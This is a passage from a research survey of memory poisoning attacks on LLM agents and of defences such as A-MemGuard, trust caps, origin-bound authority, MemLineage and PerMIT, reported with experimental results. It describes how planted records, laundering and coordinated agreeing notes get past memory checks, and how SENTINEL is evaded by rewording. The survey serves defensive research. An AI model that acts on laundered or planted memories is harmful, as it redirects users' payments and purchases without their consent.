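| No attack, but the records with the answers are untrusted | 85.8% | Not tested | 4.2% |

The small bonus had no detectable effect (p = 0.80). The 70.0% is a best case because none of the harmless untrusted records contained an answer, so removing them only made the search easier.

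When the answers came from untrusted sources, the search with the large bonus never returned a record that contained an answer. The agent usually declined to answer, which is better than giving a false answer but leaves the memory almost useless. Even with the large bonus, planted records still filled 8.8% of the results in the test with a trusted history, probably because they matched the question closely enough to rank ahead of less relevant trusted records, as in the cat-food example.

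Karunanidhi argues that no weight can solve this, because the attacker's advantage in similarity is about as large as the normal differences between records. The experiment covered only two settings with one embedding model, so an intermediate weight might do better on other data. Karunanidhi proposes limiting untrusted records to a fixed share of the results instead, but hasn't built this. The limit would leave room for the vet's e-mail, although an attacker with several well-matched notes could fill the untrusted share first.

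### Capping trust by source

Singh, in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, tested a cap in place of a bonus. The memory keeps a probability for each possible value of a fact, such as which database a project uses, and updates it with every new report. How much a report counts depends on its trust:

$$r = \min(\text{source}, \text{content})$$

The content score measures how confident the wording is. In the tests, a false claim in an authoritative style scored 0.96 and a hesitant one 0.25, so an attacker who controls the wording can control this score. With the cap, a confidently worded claim from a website with a source score of 0.2 gets only 0.2.

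If a fact has two possible values, each report multiplies the odds of the reported value by $r/(1-r)$. At $r = 0.2$ the factor is 0.25, so every false report from the website makes the false value less likely. At $r = 0.6$ the factor is 1.5, so an attacker can make the false value more likely than the true one by repeating it.

In simulations, Singh set four trusted reports against a growing number of false ones from a source with a score of 0.2. The table shows how often the false value won.

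| Rule | 1 false report | 3 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest report wins | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Most frequent value wins | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Trust from wording alone | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Trust capped by source | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The cap held for source scores up to 0.5 and failed above about 0.55, as the formula predicts. The same formula gives a limit of $1/n$ for $n$ candidate values, so a source with a score of 0.4 would be safe with two candidate values but not with three.

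The cap also lowers accuracy when true corrections come from a low-trust source. When the source had a score of 0.3, accuracy fell from 100% without the cap to 54% with it. The cap stops a well-worded record from outscoring its source, but it has the same basic drawback as the large bonus.

Karunanidhi had a model answer questions from records that a real search returned. Singh mainly simulated the updates and assigned the source scores by hand, but also included a small coding assistant as a demonstration. The cap also fails if a trusted tool passes on the attacker's text under its own name.

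### Comparing the reasoning that memories suggest

A record may look harmless until the agent applies it to a particular request. For example, a rule to answer urgent-looking e-mails first sounds sensible but favours phishing. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A-MemGuard*, try to detect such records by comparing what different memories suggest for the same request:

1. The program retrieves several memories, normally four.
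2. For each memory separately, the model writes out the reasoning that it suggests and reduces this to a short chain of things and relations.
3. The program measures how far each chain departs from the others and removes memories whose chains depart too far.
4. It saves the rejected chains as "lessons". Before the agent acts, the program compares its plan with these lessons and has the agent reconsider if the plan resembles one.

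The table shows how A-MemGuard performed against AgentPoison, an attack that plants records that the agent retrieves when a request contains a trigger. It gives the end-to-end attack success rate and the accuracy on normal requests, first without the defence and then with it. DPR and REALM are retrieval methods.

| Agent, model and retrieval | Attack success | Normal accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Medical records, GPT-4o-mini, DPR | 100% → 36.2% | 83.0% → 71.3% |
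| Medical records, Llama, DPR | 100% → 36.2% | 62.5% → 63.8% |
| Medical records, GPT-4o-mini, REALM | 100% → 12.8% | 76.6% → 75.1% |
| Medical records, Llama, REALM | 100% → 6.4% | 48.9% → 39.2% |
| General questions, GPT-4o-mini, DPR | 36.0% → 23.3% | 63.0% → 76.7% |
| General questions, Llama, DPR | 48.1% → 42.9% | 51.9% → 66.0% |
| General questions, GPT-4o-mini, REALM | 28.2% → 18.0% | 71.1% → 77.3% |
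| General questions, Llama, REALM | 53.8% → 34.4% | 59.5% → 54.2% |

A-MemGuard cuts attack success by over 95%, according to its abstract. On the medical agent, that figure matches the retrieval stage, where the success rate fell from 100% to about 2% or less, but the attack still succeeded end to end in up to 36.2% of cases. The medical percentages are consistent with 47 test cases, which would give the 36.2% a margin of error of about 14 points. Against a MINJA-style attack on exam questions, the defence lowered the success rate from about 67% to 26% with GPT-4o-mini and from 66% to 23% with Llama.

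A-MemGuard worked better when it had more memories to compare. On the medical agent with Llama and DPR, retrieving eight memories instead of two lowered the attack success rate from 42% to 4%. The check against lessons, the only part that runs just before an action, seems to add little security. Removing the lessons raised the attack success rate from 36% to 41%, though it also lowered normal accuracy from 64% to 38%.

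### Planting records that agree

Wei, Yang and colleagues assume that only a small part of the memory is malicious. But A-MemGuard compares only the retrieved records, and attackers write their records to match the request. If three of four retrieved records are planted and agree, A-MemGuard would treat the legitimate record as the outlier, remove it, and save its reasoning as a mistake to avoid.

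Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) built an attack of this kind in *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*. They plant three records made to look like the agent's own notes that it has already done a required check. Ten more records then cite the earlier ones as precedent.

| Agent | No defence | With A-MemGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Medical records | 100% | 100% |
| Question answering | 52% | 46% |
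| Shopping | 48% | 38% |

With 50 trials per condition, the two small reductions could be due to chance. The attack was less effective where the agent could see other evidence, such as product listings, when it decided.

This was a hard test for A-MemGuard because the attacker could write directly to memory and label the records as the agent's own verified work. The poisoned runs also appear to have started from an empty memory, so there may have been no legitimate records to form a different consensus. The results confirm that planted records that agree with each other can defeat the method, but they don't show how many an attacker would need in a memory already full of legitimate records.

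Karamchandani and colleagues also propose a defence, SENTINEL, which looks for signs of forgery, such as a note that cites more earlier runs than the memory contains. It lowered the attack's success rate to between 0% and 6% and rejected none of 326 harmless records. But the researchers based its list of suspicious phrases on their own attack. In a preliminary test, SENTINEL gave no significant protection against an attacker who knew the patterns and reworded the records.

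A comparison also needs at least two records. The version of A-MemGuard in *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark for poisoning during memory formation, skips the check when there is only one record. It would also skip the check in the eTAMP experiments on WebArena, which gave the agent a single stored run.

Two other designs address planted agreement more directly. *MemShield*, by Deshmukh and Das, looks for signs of coordination in the metadata of retrieved records. *Before It Persists* stores an observation as evidence and treats it as a belief only if it has enough independent support and no conflicts. It is hard to tell which records are independent, since one seller can post from several accounts.

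### Costs when nobody is attacking

Most of what an agent stores and retrieves is harmless, but a defence has to check all of it. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measured the side effects of four simple defences on five long, attack-free conversations from the LoCoMo memory test. Each condition had 255 questions and three runs.

| Defence | Extra tokens | False alarms | Change in accuracy |
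|---|---|---|---|
| Eight patterns for injection phrases | 0% | None | +0.7 points |
| Source check | 0% | None | +0.8 points |
| Model screens each message before storage | 1.5% | 0.4% of messages | +4.7 points |
| Model screens each retrieved memory | 3.0% | 2.2% of retrieved memories | +0.6 points |
| All four | 4.5% | 0.4% of messages, 1.3% of retrieved memories | +4.7 points |

No defence measurably reduced accuracy, though a loss of one or two points could have gone unnoticed. The gains of 4.7 points are probably not real benefits, because blocking one message changes which memories the system extracts afterwards. Even the source check, which never blocked anything, came out 9 points above the baseline in one conversation. (It couldn't block anything, because the test treats every message as the user's.)

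The model that screened retrieved memories withheld at least one memory on 14.9% of the questions. In an audit of 50 removals, the memory's content justified only 2. Of the others, 26 removed something relevant to the question, but only 3 of those 26 turned a right answer into a wrong one, so most of these errors did not show up in accuracy. The screening model saw each memory without the question or the original conversation, which probably made harmless fragments look suspicious.

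An earlier version of the study reported that this defence lowered accuracy by 4.4 points. Bhowmik later found that 2.9 of those points came from running the defended and undefended agents on different models.

More elaborate defences may have larger drawbacks than these. A-MemGuard, for example, has the model write a separate line of reasoning for every retrieved memory, and in its own tests one medical agent lost almost 12 points of normal accuracy.

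### Why attack success rate isn't enough

In the trust-score experiment with GPT-4o-mini, no poisoned record entered memory, but the memory was empty. An attack success rate of zero can therefore mean either that the memory resisted the attack or that it no longer returns anything useful. An attack can also do damage without producing the attacker's answer, such as when planted records displace the evidence and the agent gives up.

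Karunanidhi therefore reports the share of the original accuracy that remains under attack. This share was 35% without the trust bonus ($0.300/0.850$), 37% with the small bonus and 56% with the large one.

For web agents, this measure needs a correction, because they complete many tasks without any memory. If $s_0$ is the success rate without memory, $s_m$ the rate with a clean memory and $s_d$ the rate with a defended memory under attack, the share of the memory's benefit that survives is

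$$B = \frac{s_d - s_0}{s_m - s_0}$$

On WebArena, ReasoningBank raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate from 40.5% to 48.8%. A defence that rejected every record would return the agent to about 40.5%, which is 83% of its success rate with memory, but $B$ would be zero. Because memory adds only about 8 points, measuring $B$ precisely would take many more tasks or repeated runs.

### No attack tests on WebArena

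None of the experiments above tested a defence against planted records on WebArena or on live websites. The shopping agent that Karamchandani and colleagues attacked chose from three product listings in a simulation. *Before It Persists* is closer to web use because it uses an adversarial version of MM-BrowseComp, a set of browsing questions that involve images, but its agents don't do WebArena's shopping and editing tasks.

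Wang, Dong and colleagues tested their MemGuard system on WebArena, as described earlier, and on Mind2Web's recorded websites, both times without an attacker. On Mind2Web, it beat ReasoningBank by 3.5 to 5.6 points.

Source-based defences may be especially hard to transfer to the web, because much of what an agent learns there comes from pages that strangers can edit. A strong penalty for untrusted sources could have the same effect as in the LongMemEval test where the answers were untrusted. A stored run also mixes the user's request with text from shops and reviewers, so a single source label can't describe all of it.

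## Defences with proofs: tying a memory's authority to its origin

The defences in the previous section mostly try to judge whether a record is false or malicious, but its text often doesn't show this. Another group of defences limits what a record may cause, without making that judgement. An agent can read a note from a stranger's web page and mention it to the user, but can't spend money because of it. The program applies a short fixed rule to the record's source, so researchers can prove statements about the rule. The proofs assume that the program knows each record's true source.

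### Labels that follow the information

Information-flow control is an older method from computer security in which a program labels data and keeps the labels up to date as data are copied and combined. The simplest version for agent memory has two labels. Text that the user types is trusted, and text from the web is untrusted. Anything derived from several sources takes the lowest label among them:

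$$\text{label}(m) = \min_{o \in \text{sources}(m)} \text{label}(o)$$

Suppose the user types that the cat eats dry food, and a shop's page recommends a brand. A note that combines the two is untrusted, but the agent can still use it to answer a question. Before a purchase, a gate (ordinary code outside the model) checks the labels of the records the order is based on and refuses the purchase or asks the user.

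This rule leaves the vet's e-mail in the search results, whereas a trust bonus in the search would push it out. The label also stays with the text when the agent moves to another site, as in the eTAMP attack.

### How laundering removes the label

Laundering means that a claim survives in memory while its untrusted origin disappears. The litter-tray example shows how this can happen:

1. A seller writes in the description of a litter tray that dry cat food should come from Harbour Pets. The program labels the page untrusted.
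2. The agent buys the tray, and a model summarises the run as "User's routine for dry cat food: order from Harbour Pets."
3. The program stores the summary as the agent's own note.
4. A month later, the user asks for cat food. The agent retrieves the note and orders from Harbour Pets.

A content filter finds nothing to flag at step 3, because the note reads like an ordinary preference. A derivation record, which lists each note's sources, should still link the note to the product page. But that link is lost if the summarising code doesn't pass on the page's identifier, or if a model that estimates each source's influence gives the page a low score. A defence that trusts notes with no known untrusted source then approves the order.

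Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, tested how often small open models launder memories by recording outside content as the user's history or an established workflow. On tasks adapted from AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark, 96% to 100% of the memories were laundered. With Qwen2.5-3B, the figure was 99.0%, but only 8.3% of the attacks led to the harmful action. An agent can therefore have a low attack success rate even when its memory is full of mislabelled records.

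The instructions for writing these memories didn't ask the model to keep track of sources, which probably raised the laundering rate. But mentioning sources in the notes wasn't enough when nothing enforced the distinction between them. In 30 synthetic attacks on Qwen2.5-3B, 96.7% succeeded with these notes, compared with 86.7% with ordinary notes.

### Origin-bound authority

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) proposes a design that should withstand three kinds of laundering. The first is the self-summarisation described above. The second is a trusted-tool echo, in which a tool the agent trusts returns the attacker's text. The third is manufactured corroboration, in which the attacker plants several records that agree with each other, much as in the attack on A-MemGuard.

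When the program stores a record, it labels what the record may be used for. Untrusted content can't support an action, the agent's own notes can inform answers, and statements from the user or a trusted tool can support actions. A summary takes the lowest label among its sources. A tool's output takes the lowest label among everything that went into the call, because the program can't see what happens inside the tool. Tracking origin through tool calls matters for source-based defences in general. In a simulation by Singh, routing false reports through a trusted tool raised the attack success rate from 0% to 100%, and labelling the reports by their original source brought it back to 0%.

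When the agent proposes an action, the gate looks at the value that matters for security, such as the recipient of a payment. If an untrusted record supplied that value, the gate allows the action in only two cases:

- At least two independent trusted sources confirm the value.
- The user approves this particular action. The approval names the tool, value and amount, and works only once.

For instance, a supplier might e-mail the details of a new bank account. If both the company's supplier registry and the bank's confirmation service list the account, the agent can pay into it without asking the user. Few facts about cat food have two such sources, so the shopping agent would usually have to ask.

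When Louck removed the two-source route, the agent's success on legitimate tasks fell from 96% to 77%, while attacks still failed. The sources also have to be independent. In tests on three models, an attacker who controlled one source never succeeded, but one who controlled two independent sources succeeded 67% of the time. Requiring three sources stopped that attack.

### What the theorems state and assume

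Louck calls a defence malleable if laundering can raise the authority it gives a record. If $D(x)$ is the authority of record $x$, this means that some series of laundering steps $\tau$ gives

$$D(\tau(x)) > D(x)$$

To test the design, Louck described the memory in TLA+, a language for modelling a system as states and steps, and used a program called TLC to visit every state the model can reach. The model has three memory slots, at most two sessions and a threshold of two confirming sources. The security condition is that no untrusted record causes a consequential action without the required confirmation or approval.

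There are three theorems about this model:

- A gate that decides from a record's content, or from a derivation link that laundering can change, breaks the security condition. TLC found a sequence in which the attacker writes a record, the agent paraphrases it, and the agent acts on it.
- Without labels fixed at the time of writing, the condition also fails.
- With origin-bound authority, the condition holds in all 3,270 reachable states.

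Louck also checked that no single step can break the condition if it starts from a state that meets the condition and some structural requirements. A handwritten argument extends this to any number of records and sessions, so a computer has checked only part of the general result.

The first theorem is too broad if taken literally, because a gate that refuses every action fits the description and is safe. The useful version is that if a laundered note and a legitimate note have the same text and the same derivation record, a gate that sees nothing else has to treat them alike.

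The third theorem is partly true by design, since the formal model's gate allows an action only when the security condition holds. TLC also shows that no other step can undermine the gate. For example, paraphrasing in the formal model changes a record's text and derivation link but not its origin. In a real agent, a summary is a new record, so the program still has to work out that the agent had read an untrusted page before writing it. The safe approach is to count everything in the language model's input as a source. Origin-bound authority therefore still needs some tracking, but it treats a record as untrusted when the tracking is uncertain.

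All three results also assume that the program labels each record correctly by the channel it came through, and that the attacker can't forge labels or the user's approval.

Louck then compared the design with simple versions of other defences on eight models. The table gives attack success rates.

| How the defence decides | Direct attack | Laundered attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84% | 68% |
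| By content | 0% | 68% |
| By derivation record | 0% | 47% |
| Assumes that memory is clean | 84% | 68% |
| By origin | 0% | 0% |

Louck wrote a rule to represent each type of defence instead of running the published systems, and the laundering steps remove the information that some of these rules use. The zeros for origin-bound authority also follow from its rule once the labels are correct. A more informative test used the memory system Mem0, where attacks succeeded in 50% of 96 runs without the defence and in none with it. The defence worked because the program kept the labels outside the text that Mem0 rewrote.

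### MemLineage, the non-amplification firewall and PerMIT

Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, rely on the derivation record that Louck distrusts. Their system signs every memory and keeps a log that shows any later tampering. It also links each new memory $c$ to the memories $p$ that the model had in its input, and gives each link a weight $w$ for how much $p$ influenced $c$. With risk levels from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external), the new memory gets

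$$\text{risk}(c) = \max_{p} \; \mathbf{1}[w(p,c) > \tau] \cdot \text{risk}(p)$$

where $\tau$ is now a threshold. The accompanying theorem is that a memory stays untrusted if every link on some path back to an untrusted source is above the threshold.

That condition can fail after repeated summarising. In one of Ouyang and Hou's schedules, the weights of successive links are 0.90, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, the label lasts through four summaries and disappears at the fifth. By default, a memory with no link above the threshold counts as trusted. An attacker can also benefit if the agent stores a note without naming its source. A strict setting blocks sensitive actions based on memories without a recorded source, but it also blocks a plain reminder the user wrote.

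In simulated tests, signatures alone stopped one of three types of attack, while MemLineage stopped all three. Those tests gave every link a weight of 1, so they don't show how well MemLineage works with estimated weights.

MemLineage's main advantage is that it checks each detail of an action separately. In 13 tasks that mixed trusted and untrusted material, this let the agent complete 9 while still blocking all 13 of the attacker's values. The agent completed none under a rule that blocked any action with untrusted text in view. In a bill payment, for example, MemLineage replaced the attacker's account with the one on a trusted bill.

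The "non-amplification firewall" by Xu, Xiao and colleagues is closer to Louck's design. Rewriting a claim must never give it more authority than its least trusted source. Riskier actions need more authority. Reading requires only an external source, following a saved workflow to a page requires the user's own history, and posting, buying or changing a password requires a recorded confirmation. If several memories match a detail of the action, the firewall uses the least trusted one.

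No unauthorised high-risk action got past the firewall when the labels were correct. In a small web test, all 20 attacks changed data on a local server when there was no defence. None did with the firewall, which also allowed all five confirmed actions. But the firewall can approve an action only if the program retrieves the confirming record. When the researchers added 20 distracting memories, 79.4% of legitimate actions passed with ten search results and 99.0% with twenty.

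*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) goes further by hiding untrusted text from the main agent. A second model, which has no tools, searches the untrusted memory, and the agent receives only a reference to the result. The user or a checking model must approve the exact value before the text is released. The researchers used Lean, a proof checker, to verify the single-user core for runs of any length. They proved that anything passed to a sensitive tool is either text that the user typed or a value approved for that tool. They also proved that if two runs differ only in their hidden text and produce the same displays and decisions, the agent behaves the same in both.

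| Design | When a memory's source is unclear | How outside information can lead to an action | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin-bound authority | Distrusts it | Two independent sources or the user's approval | Computer-checked for a small model, partly extended by hand |
| MemLineage | Trusts it by default | A trusted record supplies the value, or the user decides | Short handwritten proof |
| Firewall | Distrusts it | Recorded confirmation | Handwritten sketch |
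| PerMIT | Distrusts all outside content | Approval of the exact value | Computer-checked for the single-user core |

### What the proofs leave out

In these designs, "trusted" describes where a record came from, so a trusted record can still be false. If the user approves the wrong bank account, the payment still satisfies every rule. Louck's design also leaves ordinary answers unprotected, so an agent could recommend Harbour Pets because of the planted note, and the user could then place the order themselves. PerMIT gives these answers more protection because the agent can't read the note until someone approves it, but approved text can still mislead.

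Separate approvals can also combine to allow an action the user never wanted. PerMIT's approval applies to a value and a tool, regardless of the task or the other details. PerMIT therefore accepts an address that the user approved for one e-mail as the recipient of a later e-mail with different contents.

Wrong labels undermine all the guarantees. When Xu, Xiao and colleagues forged 10% of the confirmations, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, and when they labelled 10% of the risky actions as less risky than they were, 11.2% of attacks succeeded. When 20% of the labels were missing instead, no attack succeeded, but only 81.4% of legitimate actions passed.

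A user can cause a wrong label by pasting the seller's text into the chat. Louck's rule assigns labels by channel, so it would treat the text as the user's own. PerMIT treats pasted text as untrusted, but it can't detect a claim that the user read somewhere and typed out. The "Summarize with AI" links that Microsoft found raise the same problem.

A record that was accurate when it was written can also go out of date and still keep its label. If the user typed in spring that the cat eats the 5 kg bag, the statement is still trusted in August. Rules that put the user's statements first could make this worse, since the old statement would outrank the vet's newer e-mail.

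### What source-gated memory costs

*Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) measured the drawbacks of such a defence with six models. Each model acted as an office assistant for 60 simulated sessions, handling requests such as paying an invoice. The user stated 20 details directly, and another 15 legitimate details appeared only in outside documents. Thirty planted items were meant to redirect payments or data. Motwani repeated this five times per model, so each model faced 150 planted items in total.

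In the labels-only condition, the agent could see whether each memory was labelled as trusted, but nothing enforced the labels. In the enforcement condition, the program required confirmation before an action that used an untrusted value and never merged trusted with untrusted records. Untrusted records expired after 20 sessions in both conditions. Each cell gives the result without a defence, with labels only and with enforcement. The last column comes from runs without an attacker.

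| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Requests completed correctly without involving the user |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% / 67% / 5% | 100% / 93% / 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% / 0% / 0% | 100% / 75% / 86% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% / 1% / 0% | 95% / 82% / 86% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% / 15% / 0% | 98% / 90% / 86% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% / 0% / 0% | 100% / 70% / 86% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% / 1% / 0% | 89% / 75% / 86% |

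Labels alone protected four of the models almost completely, but Llama acted on untrusted memories in 347 of the 349 cases where it had no trusted alternative. With enforcement, attacks still succeeded 5% of the time because the simulated user approved one in ten bad confirmation requests. When the user approved half of them, attacks on Llama succeeded 15% of the time. Models that declined to use untrusted values never asked the user to confirm them.

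With enforcement, every model completed 86% of requests without involving the user because each of the 15 outside details cost one exchange, and there were 105 requests with a known answer:

$$1 - \frac{15}{105} \approx 86\%$$

After that exchange, the program stored the detail as the user's own statement. The share of requests that need such an exchange therefore depends on how many different outside facts the agent uses. If the same 15 facts served 210 requests, the share would be about 7%.

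The other 14% of requests took different forms depending on the model.

| Model | Agent asked although it had the detail | Program asked for confirmation | Detail missing from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 10% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 12% | 0% | 2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6% | 1% | 7% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 2% | 6% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 13% | 0% | 1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 9% | 0% | 5% |

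Some of the missing details had expired, and others had never entered memory. GPT-6 Luna, for example, saved none of the eight legitimate payment accounts that arrived in outside documents, even without a defence. Missing details didn't make tasks fail in these tests, because the simulated user always knew the answer. A real user might not know it, or might copy the attacker's value from the same e-mail.

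Labels without enforcement hurt the cautious models more than enforcement did. The program merged the user's answers with untrusted notes on the same subject, and the lowest-label rule made the merged record untrusted. The answers expired with that record, so the agent asked for them again. 80 of Gemini's 155 exchanges with the user were about something the user had already supplied. Keeping trusted and untrusted records separate solved this.

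The planted texts were fixed and didn't adapt to the defence. No fact changed during the 60 sessions, so the tests don't cover stale statements from the user. Motwani's workload also had no second trusted source to confirm an outside detail. In Louck's design, such a source would avoid some of the questions.

Source labels also made it easier to clean up after an attack. When Motwani withdrew the hostile documents at the end of each run, the program removed every planted memory if it had recorded sources. Without source records, 67% to 93% of the saved items remained. Motwani didn't count how many legitimate memories the clean-up removed. It probably removed some, because the program labelled notes by session, so a correct fact noted after a hostile document in the same session would also have been deleted.
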